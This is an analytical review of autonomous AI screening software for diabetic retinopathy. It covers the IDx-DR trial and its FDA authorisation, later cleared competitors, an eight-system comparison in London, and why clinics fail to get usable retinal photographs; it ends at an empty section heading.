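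The negative predictive values in the lower rows are high partly because few patients have the disease. At 5% prevalence, a clinic that cleared everyone without taking a photograph would be right 95% of the time. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity stays the same. A clinic whose patients have well-controlled diabetes may have a larger share of cases near the threshold, where the software missed most often, so the software could miss more than 6 of the clinic's 50 cases.

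### Is the software better than an eye specialist?

Abràmoff and colleagues compare their 87% with the lower percentages that ophthalmologists reached in the three earlier studies. The trial can't show that the software is better than the specialists, because no ophthalmologist examined its participants for comparison.

The earlier studies date from 1993, 2002 and 2004 and involved different patients and doctors. Abràmoff's team also quoted only the doctors' sensitivity. Any test can catch more disease by flagging more people, so a sensitivity figure means little without the matching specificity. A doctor who catches 73% of cases and rarely raises a false alarm may be using a stricter threshold rather than performing worse. The three percentages also don't show how serious the missed disease was.

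The pivotal trial alone makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that the software finds mtmDR as reliably as a typical specialist. Settling the question would require ophthalmologists and the software to examine the same people, with an independent reading centre judging both. A separate registered study, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computer Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy Compared to Clinical Examination (CDDR)*, was designed to test whether IDx-DR is non-inferior to a dilated examination by board-certified ophthalmologists.

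Specialists also look for other diseases, an advantage the comparison leaves out. In the trial, the graders noticed an enlarged optic cup in 11 people. The cup is the hollow in the middle of the optic disc, and a large one can be a sign of glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. In 26 people, they saw small deposits called drusen or wasting of the pigment layer behind the retina, both possible signs of age-related macular degeneration.

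The software flagged 5 of the 11 people with enlarged cups and 13 of the 26 with possible signs of macular degeneration, although it was not testing for either disease. Abràmoff's team estimate that two of the 6 people with enlarged cups it did not flag had glaucoma. The software also missed 25 people with mtmDR, the condition it was testing for. The researchers describe the findings on the other two diseases as observations only, partly because the confidence intervals include zero, but the interval for 13 people out of 819 can't include zero. Their stronger argument is that there is good evidence for screening people for retinopathy, but not for glaucoma or macular degeneration.

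A patient who never sees an eye doctor loses nothing because the software doesn't check for glaucoma, but one who stops going because the software keeps clearing her could lose a good deal. The FDA tried to prevent this with a warning on the label that people with diabetes may be at higher risk of glaucoma and should see an eye care provider about it. Its 2018 announcement, reproduced by Drug Discovery and Development, added that patients still need a complete eye examination at 40, at 60 and whenever they have symptoms. On that schedule alone, a 41-year-old without symptoms could go almost two decades between complete examinations.

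### The developer's part in the trial

Abràmoff, the paper's lead author, was also the founder and chief executive of IDx, Healio reported. IDx's protocol, *A Multicenter Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device* (2017), lists him as study chair and medical monitor. He therefore stood to gain a great deal from a good result in the trial he led.

The trial had better protection against this conflict than many company studies. The FDA advised on the endpoints, statistical tests and design. In addition to CCR's lock on the software, the trial had a contract research firm, Emmes, manage the data and audit the clinics. The published protocol is a second version, dated 17 August 2017, after enrolment had ended. A late revision can let a company adjust its goals to fit the results, but IDx had no access to the results at that stage unless the data were already final.

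These safeguards make it unlikely that anyone tampered with the numbers, but they don't prevent favourable presentation. The "superiority" label, the photograph-only figure for urgent cases and the comparison with ophthalmologists all make the software look somewhat better than the data alone would. The counts, 173 of 198 and 556 of 621, are the most trustworthy part of the paper.

### Why the FDA accepted the risk

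IDx applied through the De Novo route, which Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018) describes as the path for novel devices of low to moderate risk. The FDA had no earlier device of the same kind to compare with IDx-DR. The agency had designated IDx-DR a "Breakthrough Device", which entitled it to a faster review, according to a notice from the University of Iowa (2018), where the research behind the company began. IDx filed on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted the request on 11 April.

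The FDA weighed the harm of a wrong result against the benefit to patients of easier screening. Photographing the eye carries little physical risk, so the main danger is a false negative, which could delay treatment. The agency relied on the disease's slow progression, repeat screening and patients' usual visits to an eye doctor to limit that harm.

A second screening a year later helps mainly because the disease may have progressed by then. In the 24-person study, the software nearly always gave the same person the same result, which suggests that repeat screenings are not independent chances to catch the disease. If they were independent, a program that misses 12.8% of cases once would miss only about 1.6% twice in a row (0.128 × 0.128).

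For retinopathy, that is probably enough. The software detected every case at level 43 or above, so a patient it misses at level 35 has a good chance of a correct result if she is screened again after her disease gets worse. The argument is weaker for macular edema, which can threaten a patient's sight even when the software detects little abnormality in her photographs.

The FDA worried less about false positives. A specialist examines the patient before anyone treats her, so a false positive should not lead to unnecessary laser treatment or injections. The agency added that a yearly examination by an eye care professional is already the recommended standard, so a mistaken referral sends the patient to an appointment she should have had. That is true for the individual patient, but the test is attractive because most patients can skip that appointment, and at a prevalence of 5%, two out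 of three people whom a clinic refers would not have mtmDR. The FDA did mention "alarm fatigue", the tendency to take warnings less seriously after many false ones.

The FDA listed wider access to screening and earlier treatment as potential benefits. It was right to call them potential, since the trial had measured accuracy rather than attendance, treatment or vision. The application also contained no specific information on patients' views. The agency judged that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks, as long as the company met a set of conditions.

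### The conditions

The FDA placed IDx-DR in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, as a prescription device. It created a new category, the "retinal diagnostic software device", with requirements called *special controls* that apply to every product in it. These controls are now part of federal regulations, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*. The table lists them beside the evidence IDx supplied.

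| What the special controls require | What IDx supplied |
|---|---|
| Software documents, based on a hazard analysis, that cover the algorithms, the camera, cybersecurity and possible failures | A risk analysis with tests of the safeguards, and a minimum image size of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels |
| Clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, under the expected conditions of use | The trial in ten primary care practices |
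| Data on how results vary with the operator and the camera | The 24-person study |
| A training programme for taking good photographs | The four-hour course |
| A test of whether the training works | The trial again: IDx's target was usable photographs from 80% of participants, and operators managed 96% of those with a complete reference grading |
| A protocol on which software changes could affect safety or effectiveness | Rules on when a change needs a new 510(k) |
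| A label with instructions, warnings and the trial results | The IDx-DR label |

The special controls set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. A company has to measure its product's accuracy and publish the result on the label, and the FDA then judges whether that accuracy is good enough. The controls also do not assign liability for a missed case. The same requirements apply to later products, and the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for this category includes devices from AEYE Health and Eyenuk.

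The label allows clinics to use IDx-DR only with the Topcon NW400 camera. Most of the label's limits on which patients can be screened match the trial's exclusions. The trial also left out people with certain other retinal diseases, such as a blocked retinal vein, and let investigators turn away people whose blood pressure or blood sugar was unstable.

The trial's listed exclusions don't include pregnancy, but the FDA excluded pregnant women because their retinopathy can progress very rapidly. This is consistent with the rest of the agency's reasoning, because a repeat test in a year comes too late to correct a mistake if the disease can advance within months.

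The label must also warn that the device provides "a screening diagnosis only" and that it is critical to advise the patient to get follow-up care. Doctors usually distinguish screening, which picks out people who may have a disease, from diagnosis, which establishes that a particular person has it, but the phrase combines them. IDx-DR names a disease, and the clinic can act on the finding without a clinician confirming it. But the finding leads only to a referral or to another test in a year, and the specialist makes a fresh diagnosis before treating anyone. The FDA allowed software to make the screening decision alone on the understanding that a specialist would examine patients who test positive and that those who test negative would return for another test.

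## Which systems followed, and how accurate are they in independent tests?

After the FDA created a category for IDx-DR, other companies could seek clearance in it through the 510(k) route. By July 2026, the FDA had cleared systems from Eyenuk, AEYE Health and iHealthScreen, as well as two updates of IDx-DR. Clearance does not mean that a system is better than IDx-DR, and each company supplied the evidence for its own product. The best independent evidence is a comparison of eight systems on photographs from London, which includes a newer version of Eyenuk's software but not IDx-DR.

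### The systems the FDA has cleared

Most figures in the table come from summaries that the companies wrote and the FDA published: FDA (2023) for both versions of Eyenuk's EyeArt, FDA (2024) for the handheld AEYE-DS, and FDA (2026) for iPredict-DR. Innolitics reproduces the summaries for the desktop AEYE-DS and the 2022 update of IDx-DR. The date of EyeArt's first clearance comes from another copy on Innolitics. Sensitivity and specificity are for mtmDR.

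| System and clearance date | Camera | Photographs per eye | Disease results | Main study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Imageability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt v2.1.0, 3 August 2020 | Canon CR-2 AF and CR-2 Plus AF | 2 | mtmDR and vision-threatening disease, for each eye | Eyenuk's trial, 655 people | 94.4% of eyes | 86.3% of eyes | 97.3% of eyes |
| IDx-DR v2.3 (now LumineticsCore), 17 June 2022 | Topcon NW400 | 2 | mtmDR | Old photographs of 850 people from the 2018 trial | 87.7% | Little changed from 89.5% | 95.2% |
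| AEYE-DS, desktop, 10 November 2022 | Topcon NW400 | 1 or 2 | mtmDR | AEYE Health's trial, 531 people | 93.0% | 91.4% | 99.1% |
| EyeArt v2.2.0, 16 June 2023 | The two Canon cameras and the Topcon NW400 | 2 | As for v2.1.0 | Old photographs of the same 655 people, plus a new study | 95.1% of eyes | 86.1% of eyes | 99.1% of eyes |
| AEYE-DS, handheld, 23 April 2024 | Optomed Aurora | 1 | mtmDR | Two AEYE Health studies, 317 and 362 people | 92% and 93% | 94% and 89% | 99% in both |
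| iPredict-DR, 2 July 2026 | iCare DRSPlus | 2 | mtmDR | iHealthScreen's trial, 871 people analysed | 85.6% | 91.8% | 99.1% |

All of these systems can also report that the photographs are too poor to read. Like the IDx-DR trial, the new trials used a reading centre's grading of separate photographs as the reference standard.

EyeArt's figures in the table count eyes, while the other systems' figures count patients, so they aren't directly comparable. A patient needs a referral if either eye is positive, so someone with two healthy eyes has two chances of a false alarm. EyeArt v2.2.0 wrongly flagged 13.9% of the eyes without mtmDR. If its errors in a person's two eyes were unrelated, about 26% of people with two healthy eyes would get a false alarm (1 − 0.861 × 0.861). Errors in the same person probably tend to occur together, so the true share should be between 14% and 26%. EyeArt's specificity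 per patient is therefore almost certainly lower than the figure in the table, and its sensitivity per patient may be higher, because the software has two chances to detect disease when both eyes have it.

EyeArt also reports vision-threatening disease (severe or proliferative retinopathy, or DME) separately. A clinic can use that result to decide who needs an early appointment, which the US version of IDx-DR doesn't allow. In the company's re-analysis, EyeArt v2.2.0 flagged 42 of the 44 eyes with vision-threatening disease and 90 of the 1,190 without it. About two out of three flagged eyes therefore did not have vision-threatening disease, but the flag is still useful for prioritizing appointments because nearly all the eyes that did were flagged.

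### One photograph per eye

AEYE-DS needs only one photograph of each eye, centred on the macula. In the desktop trial, at seven sites in the United States and one in Israel, it flagged 53 of 57 people with mtmDR and cleared 370 of 405 without it. AEYE Health also tested the software with two photographs per eye, the number IDx-DR uses. Going by the percentages in Innolitics, the second photograph helped the software find one more case but caused 11 more false alarms, so it brought little benefit for the operator's extra work.

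*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports the desktop trial and the two handheld studies together. Dvey-Aharon is also the company's contact in its FDA applications. The paper describes results from 1,210 patients, but the 317 people in the first handheld study had already taken part in the desktop trial, so there were 893 different patients.

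The data are too thin to support the company's claim that AEYE-DS is more sensitive than IDx-DR (93% against 86% to 87% with the same camera). With only 57 cases, the 95% confidence interval for AEYE-DS runs from 83% to 97%, which covers all but about the bottom percentage point of the interval for IDx-DR. Its sensitivity would have been 88% if it had missed three more people. The two programs also examined different patients. AEYE-DS flagged everyone at level 43 or higher on the ETDRS scale in all three studies, which is reassuring, but IDx-DR did that too.

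For the second handheld study, Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report a sensitivity of 93%. The FDA summary gives 93% against a reference standard of photographs alone, and 90% when the reading centre also used OCT scans. The published confidence intervals suggest that about 40 people had mtmDR, so the difference is probably one person. The paper describes both methods but reports only the higher figure.

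The desktop trial's imageability figure of 99.1% may be too high. The figure and its confidence interval are consistent with 462 of 466 people, but the paper's table of participants lists 517. According to the paper, the main analysis is smaller because a few patients "were not able to be screened". If some of them dropped out because nobody could photograph their eyes, the share of patients who got a result was below 99.1%.

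### The newest clearance and a missing one

iPredict-DR, which the FDA cleared on 2 July 2026, is the closest to IDx-DR in both design and results. It flagged 184 of 215 people with mtmDR and cleared 602 of 656 without it. Its trial included 72 Asian participants, compared with 12 in the analysis of the IDx-DR trial.

The product is autonomous by this report's definition, although the FDA summary calls it "computer-aided detection", which usually means assistive software. Its users are primary care staff with at most half an hour of self-training, and the software indicates whether they should refer the patient. Its output includes the photographs, so a clinician can look at them.

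The iPredict-DR summary lists ETDRS level 20 as both a negative and a positive grade, presumably by mistake. If graders could not read a participant's reference photographs, the analysis counted that person as having mtmDR, so a negative result from the software counted as a false negative and a positive result as a true positive. Eight people got no usable result from the software, yet the counts for sensitivity and specificity add up to all 871, so the company must have counted those eight as either positive or negative. Eight people can't change the result much, but undisclosed decisions like this can affect reported accuracy.

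iPredict-DR's results also varied more with the operator. When three operators photographed the same 50 people, overall agreement was 91% of eyes, compared with 95% of people for the handheld AEYE-DS. iHealthScreen had set its target at 80%, which is generous for a test that is supposed to give the same patient the same answer.

Digital Diagnostics' handheld product, LumineticsGo, is not among the 510(k) clearances in this category up to July 2026. The database entry *K213037 IDx-DR v2.3* lists two clearances for the company, from 2021 and 2022, both for the desktop system. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues cite a 2024 study, led by Abràmoff, of autonomous software with Baxter's handheld RetinaVue 700 camera. They report 81% sensitivity and 82% specificity, with 76.6% sensitivity in patients with vision-threatening disease. AEYE Health sells a rival product and had an incentive to quote the least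 favorable figures. Even so, missing nearly one in four cases of vision-threatening disease would be a serious weakness in software that issues negative results without review.

### Eight systems on the same photographs

A health service can't use the companies' trials to decide which system to buy, because each trial tested a single product on a different group of patients. In 2025, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight systems on the same photographs for *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. Their search found only two earlier large comparisons of this kind. One did not name the vendors, and neither was big enough to compare groups of patients reliably.

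The researchers invited 25 vendors whose systems had, or might have had, the European certification for this class of medical device, and gave them 15 months to submit their software. Eight took part. Digital Diagnostics and iHealthScreen were invited but did not take part, and AEYE Health was not invited. The researchers point out that vendors who expected poor results may have stayed away, so the eight could be better than average.

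The photographs, about 1.2 million in total, came from all 202,886 screening visits that 126,365 people made to the North East London programme in 2021 and 2022. About 39% of the visits were by South Asian patients, 32% by white patients and 17% by Black patients. Each algorithm ran on a secure server, and the vendors never saw the human grades. The NHS and two charities paid for the work, and the researchers report no commercial interest in any of the algorithms. NEC, one of the eight vendors, also makes the programme's record-keeping software, but the researchers say nobody had used these photographs to develop any of the systems.

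The reference standard was the programme's final human grade for the worse eye. England refers patients with maculopathy (signs of diabetic damage at the macula), moderate-to-severe retinopathy or proliferative retinopathy. Its "moderate-to-severe" grade starts at ETDRS level 43, so a patient at level 35 without maculopathy counts as having mtmDR in an American trial but does not need a referral in England.

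The table gives the results for the 201,438 visits with complete grades. A positive result means the software found some sign of retinopathy or could not assess the photographs.

| System | All referable disease | Maculopathy with milder retinopathy | Moderate-to-severe retinopathy | Proliferative retinopathy | False alarms in people with no retinopathy | All visits with a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
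| NEC | 98.7% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt v3.0.0 | 98.2% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 94.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 87.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 83.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 83.5% | 98.9% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 79.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
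| Retmarker | 83.7% | 79.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

The systems differ much more in their false alarms than in how well they find serious disease. Among the 131,669 visits by people with no retinopathy, MONA raised about 5,700 false alarms and NEC about 81,000. NEC caught more disease than any other system, partly because it flagged almost three-quarters of everyone. EyeArt caught nearly as much with fewer than half as many false alarms among people without retinopathy, so the systems differ in more than how cautiously each vendor set its threshold.

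The overall sensitivity mainly reflects how well a system detects maculopathy, because 76% of the referable cases were people with maculopathy and otherwise milder retinopathy. Human graders also disagree most about these cases. In a programme this large, though, even a small percentage of missed cases can be many people. Of the 1,978 visits by people with proliferative disease, NEC missed about 10 and OphtAI about 83.

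Rudnicka and colleagues assessed how serious the misses were by looking at what happened to patients with referable disease and good eyesight. Of 18,887 such cases, each system cleared 5 to 24 that the programme had referred urgently to an eye clinic for retinopathy, and 6 to 56 that the programme had referred less urgently. Most of the other missed cases went to a local service that repeats the photographs after one, three or six months. So for most of these patients, a miss would have meant losing closer monitoring, as in the IDx-DR trial.

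### Are they better than the first human grader?

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did at least as well as the programme's first human graders at finding moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease. That conclusion depends on which human figure is used. First graders labelled 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable, the same share that the lowest-scoring system detected. But they noticed at least some retinopathy in 98.4% of those cases, and in England any retinopathy is enough to send the photographs to a more senior grader. The software's result also counts as positive if it finds any retinopathy, so 98.4% is the fairer comparison.

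Only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi exceeded the human figure for proliferative disease. The corresponding human figure for moderate-to-severe disease is 99.4%, which only NEC, EyeArt and Eyecheckup AI exceeded.

This doesn't prove that the other systems are worse than people, because the reference standard favours the human graders. A second person checks only 10% of the photographs in which the first grader sees no retinopathy. If the first grader missed disease in the rest, the evaluation counted the patient as healthy, so it marked the grader as right and any program that flagged the patient as wrong. The researchers cite earlier work in which human graders missed 2% to 4% of referable cases and 11% of mild ones. A fair test would need an independent panel to regrade a sample of the photographs that the first graders cleared.

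The systems' accuracy for serious disease hardly varied between ethnic groups, a finding that earlier trials were too small to show. Their false alarm rates did vary. Among patients without referable disease, EyeArt flagged 48.1% of Black patients and 35.8% of white patients, while DRISTi flagged 37.8% of Black patients and 54.4% of white patients. Age also made a big difference. DRISTi flagged 25.4% of people aged 30 to 44 without referable disease and 66.4% of those aged 75 or over. The researchers suggest that cataracts and small pupils spoil more photographs in older people.

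### Triage in England, autonomy in American clinics

The English evaluation tested the software for triage, in which people still grade the photographs it flags. FDA-cleared systems issue positive results without human grading. National programmes have so far made only limited use of either approach, according to Rudnicka and colleagues.

False alarms do much less harm under triage. In England a grader would look at the photographs and clear the result without the patient ever knowing, whereas an American clinic would send the patient to a specialist. At the settings in the London test, between 17% and 47% of positive results were correct. A service that used NEC's software autonomously would refer nearly three out of four patients, which would defeat the purpose of screening. MONA's 47% is close to the 53% AEYE-DS achieved in its second handheld study, where a similar share of patients had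 the disease.

The evaluation applied England's quality standards for human graders to the software. Graders must catch more than 85% of referable disease and clear more than 80% of people without it. Six of the eight systems met the first requirement, but only Remidio met both, with 87.0% and 80.9%. The second requirement is meant to prevent unnecessary hospital referrals, so it matters less if people check every positive result. The systems could have removed between 26% and 77% of visits from the graders' workload.

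The 85% standard is a poor safety test for software, because a system could meet it while missing a good deal of proliferative disease. England has no separate standard for the most severe cases. Rudnicka and colleagues sensibly propose adding one, which would use the lower end of the confidence interval for serious disease and compare it with human graders in each group of patients. They also suggest sending anyone with poor eyesight to a human grader, whatever the software's result. This would have raised sensitivity for referable disease to between 87% and 99%. It would also have raised the share of visits needing a human from 23–74% to 35–77%.

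The UK National Screening Committee, whose protocols the programme follows, received an external review of automated grading in November 2021. The London researchers answered many questions about accuracy, but not about cost. Some of them had estimated in an earlier study that triage could save the NHS £8 million to £10 million a year, but they used older software, and the team says the calculation needs updating.

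### Why the same software gets different results

EyeArt is the only FDA-cleared system that was also in the London test. In Eyenuk's trial, it wrongly flagged about 14% of eyes without mtmDR. In the London test, it flagged 39.8% of visits by people without referable disease. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the software got worse, because the London test counted patients rather than eyes. It also used version 3.0.0, which is newer than the version the FDA cleared in 2023.

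The definition of a false alarm matters even more. EyeArt flagged roughly 68,000 London visits by people without referable disease, but about half of those visits were by people with mild retinopathy, which does not need a referral in England. Six of the eight systems have a second setting for detecting more severe disease. At that setting they raised fewer false alarms and caught less referable disease, though some still found nearly all the serious cases.

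The camera can also affect the result. According to FDA records, Eyenuk ran a second study in which it photographed the same people with a Canon and a Topcon camera. EyeArt wrongly flagged 34 of 250 eyes in the Canon photographs and 22 of 248 in the Topcon photographs, and it caught almost the same number of cases with each. The difference is too small to be sure of, but it's a good reason for the FDA to clear software only for named cameras. The studies also differed in how the photographs were taken. Staff in London gave every patient dilating drops. In the AEYE-DS studies, about nine in ten people had no drops, and beginners took the photographs.

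A positive result is more likely to be correct when more of the people tested have the disease. iPredict-DR had a positive predictive value of 77%, compared with 60% for the desktop AEYE-DS, although AEYE-DS had higher sensitivity and almost the same specificity. About 25% of the people in the iPredict-DR trial had mtmDR, while 12% did in the AEYE-DS trial. At the prevalence in the AEYE-DS trial, iPredict-DR's positive predictive value would have been about 59%.

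Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count unreadable photographs. When Eyenuk counted every unreadable eye as an error, the sensitivity of EyeArt v2.2.0 fell only from 95.1% to 94.7%. The effect was much larger for some systems in London, where human graders judged the photographs from about 5,600 visits to be ungradable. Based on the published percentages, EyeArt flagged about 96% of these visits, so a person would have looked at them again. MONA flagged only about 36% and returned a negative result for the rest. MONA may be able to read photographs that human graders can't, or it may have cleared several thousand patients whose retinas nobody had seen properly. We can't tell which from the evaluation, because there is no reliable grade for those patients to compare with MONA's results.

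## What happens when the camera cannot get a usable image?

IDx-DR's main accuracy figures leave out patients whose photographs are too poor to read. These patients made up about 4% of the people counted in the 2018 trial, but about a third of patients at a German hospital that used the same software without dilating drops. So the failure rate depends on how a clinic takes the photographs as well as on the software.

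### Why photographs fail

A fundus camera sends a flash through the pupil and records the light that returns through it. A small pupil lets too little light through. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) measured the pupils of 141 patients at the German hospital, a diabetes centre in Karlsburg, for *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*. The average pupil was 4.28 mm across in patients who got a result, 3.49 mm in those whose images the software rejected, and 2.65 mm in those for whom staff couldn't obtain a full set of photographs. Only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 mm got a result.

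A cataract, a clouding of the lens behind the pupil, blurs the picture. The software rejected the photographs of about 11 of the 18 patients whose cataract obscured the view into the right eye. Pupils shrink and lenses cloud with age, so many older patients have both problems.

The patient also has to look steadily at a target, which is hard for someone with damaged central vision. This may partly explain a worrying result from Karlsburg. Of 16 patients with documented macular edema in the left eye, staff couldn't get a full set of photographs from 8, and the software rejected the photographs of about 6 others. Only about 2 of the 16 got a result, although all had a condition the software is supposed to detect. The group is small, and Hunfeld's team tested each factor separately, so age, cataract or earlier treatment could account for some of the failures.

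Operators improve quickly with practice. The software rejected 46.9% of a medical student's photographs on the first day and none on the fourth. After a 196-day break during the pandemic, it rejected 18.8%. A clinic that screens only a few patients a month may therefore have a higher failure rate than a busy one, even if its staff took the same training course.

The camera can also limit image quality. In Karlsburg, staff could not get a full set of images from 40% of the 47 patients they photographed with a Zeiss camera instead of the usual Topcon. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022) compared eight cameras designed for undilated pupils and found that 20.9% of 19,408 images were ungradable. Portable cameras can have particular trouble with lighting. *Image quality comparison of AirDoc portable retina camera versus eyer* (2024) found illumination faults in 75% of the images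 from one model and 41% of those from the other. The second model had more focus faults and more ungradable images, so a count of faults alone is a poor guide to which camera to buy.

Conditions in the examination room also affect image quality. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan et al., 2025) describes clinics in northern India where uncontrolled lighting and power problems left 26% of images ungradable. The team sealed the windows of the examination rooms and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so that their pupils widened without drops. These changes, along with better equipment and seating, raised the share of gradable images to 95.6%.

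### Retakes and drops in the 2018 trial

The IDx-DR trial allowed three attempts with natural pupils and three more after dilating drops. Abràmoff and colleagues report that 64.7% of participants succeeded at the first attempt and that 23.6% needed drops. These percentages must leave out the 33 people who never got a result. Under the protocol, those people should have used all six attempts, yet only 0.5% of participants appear in the group with five retries. Applying the percentages to the 819 people who did get a result gives these approximate counts:

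| Attempt | Drops? | People who succeeded | Running total | Share of all 852 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 530 | 530 | 62% |
| 2 | No | 70 | 600 | 70% |
| 3 | No | 26 | 626 | 73% |
| 4 | Yes | 161 | 787 | 92% |
| 5 | Yes | 28 | 815 | 96% |
| 6 | Yes | 4 | 819 | 96% |

Without dilating drops, the software would have given a result to about 73% of people instead of 96%. If the 33 people who never got a result all had drops, as the protocol required, drops produced a result for 193 of the 226 people who still needed one (85%). Most of those 193 got their result at the first attempt after dilation. Repeating the photographs without drops helped far fewer people. A clinic that buys the software for its 96% imageability (the share of people examined who get a disease result) also has to stock the drops and allow time for them to work.

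### Who belongs in the denominator?

The 96.1% in the paper is 819 out of 852, with 33 failures. The FDA's summary, reproduced by Innolitics, gives 33 failures in one place and 38 failures among 857 people in another. The second count implies 95.6%, although the summary gives 819 out of 852 beside it. The counts differ in whether five people are recorded as lacking a result from the software or a grading from the reading centre.

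A more important choice was to include only people with a complete reference grading in both denominators. Some of the 40 people excluded for this reason may have had eyes that are hard for anyone to photograph. If the software failed for all 40, its imageability was 92% (819 of 892), and if it succeeded for all 40, it was 96.3%. A clinic can't exclude such patients in advance, so it should expect a figure in that range even if it follows the trial's procedure exactly.

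How a screening service handles people without a result also affects its overall accuracy. The reading centre found mtmDR in 10 of the 33 people in the paper who had no result. Adding all 33 to the main analysis, which included 198 people with mtmDR, gives 208 people with the disease and 644 without it.

| | Leave the 33 out | Refer all 33 | Do nothing about the 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with mtmDR who get a referral | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 173 of 208 (83.2%) |
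| People without mtmDR who get no referral | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) |
| Everyone who gets a referral | 238 of 819 (29.1%) | 271 of 852 (31.8%) | 238 of 852 (27.9%) |

If the clinic refers all 33, sensitivity rises slightly because the 10 people with mtmDR are referred. Specificity falls by about three percentage points because the 23 without it are referred too. If the clinic does nothing, the number of people with mtmDR who get no referral rises from 25 to 35. The software and its accuracy on readable photographs are the same in both cases. The middle column assumes that everyone attends the appointment, so a real clinic will probably find a smaller share of cases.

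### How often do routine clinics get a result?

Three studies from ordinary outpatient clinics had mixed results. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports on a clinic in Thunder Bay, Canada, that used EyeArt. *Real-world integration of an autonomous artificial intelligence system for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Gil, Arad and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AEYE-DS in an Israeli endocrinology clinic, with a novice operator and no pupil-dilating drops. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening* (Joseph, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial at five Australian sites, including general practices and endocrinology clinics.

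Two reports also come from Karlsburg. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) followed a larger group there over a longer period than Hunfeld's team did, so many of the same patients probably appear in both.

| Study | Software | Use of drops | Share with a disease result | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abràmoff and colleagues, US trial | IDx-DR | After three failed attempts | 96.1% | 852 people with a reference grading |
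| Gil and colleagues, Israel | AEYE-DS | None | 95.7% | 256 people |
| Atta, Canada | EyeArt | 3 people | 93.6% | 202 people |
| Joseph and colleagues, Australia | An AI system built into the camera | Camera for undilated pupils | 86.6% | Images from 863 people |
| Poschkamp and colleagues, Germany | IDx-DR | None | 66.7% | 1,716 people |
| Hunfeld and colleagues, Germany | IDx-DR | None, and no retakes | 63.4% | 875 people |

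The Canadian result is impressive because the patients' average age was 71 and almost none of them needed drops. The clinic used an iCare camera. In a conference abstract about the same project, Bhambhwani, Di Matteo and Whitestone (2025) disclose that Bhambhwani had grants from both iCare and Eyenuk, which makes EyeArt. Those grants are a reason to want confirmation from another clinic, though a count of completed examinations is harder to slant than most results.

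The German figures are close to what the American trial achieved at the first attempt, though much worse than its final results. To imitate a busy clinic, Hunfeld's team didn't let operators retake photographs that the software had rejected. Under that rule, the American trial's figure would have been about 62%, compared with 63.4% in Karlsburg. The comparison is rough, because the German study also included children and people with known retinopathy, whom the US label excludes. Still, it suggests that the lack of retakes and dilating drops accounts for much of the gap.

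The German researchers, Hunfeld and colleagues, avoided drops because widening the pupil can, rarely, trigger a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure. They cite a study in which this happened to 2 of 6,760 people aged 55 and over. That risk seems too small to justify leaving a third of patients without a result, provided staff know what to do if it happens. Drops also take time, which may be the bigger obstacle in practice.

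American clinics have published less on this point. Goldstein and colleagues count the monthly examinations at four US health centres that use LumineticsCore, but not the examinations that ended without a result. *Findings from a Statewide Teleretina Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program in Arkansas* (2023) reports that 23 of 668 sessions (3.4%) were uninterpretable. But people read those photographs, and they gave a diagnosis in another 178 sessions in which the images were blurry or a field was missing. The Arkansas figure therefore doesn't show how often autonomous software would fail on the same patients.

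### Software that accepts almost everything

A low failure rate is good news only if the photographs are readable. Duggal's team found that their software accepted 99.5% of 686 eyes at a health centre in Punjab, whereas human graders judged 50 of the 686 ungradable. The software rejected only about 4 of those 50, and it accepted all 21 that had a cataract.

*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) reports an even wider gap. The software rejected no images from general practice, while human quality controllers judged 18.6% of them ungradable. Software like this would score 100% for imageability, but some patients would get a negative result from photographs that a careful person would have rejected. A "no result" is safer for these patients because the clinic then knows they still need an examination.

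Human graders also vary in how many images they reject. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) found that the share of images called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27% among readers in one American programme. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reported an early test on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, in which the regional grader, the algorithm or both rejected 4,595 of 29,943 images (15%). When adjudicators reviewed a sample of the images on which the two disagreed, they sided with the algorithm 70.9% of the time. Disagreement with one human grader therefore doesn't prove that the software is wrong, although a program that rejects no images is hard to defend.

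Software can also be too strict about image quality. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of systems in clinical use, cites a study in which the software rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist only 16%. Software that strict sends many patients for examinations they might not have needed. Because each developer chooses how strict to be, a buyer needs to see imageability and accuracy measured on the same patients.

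### Who is left without a result?

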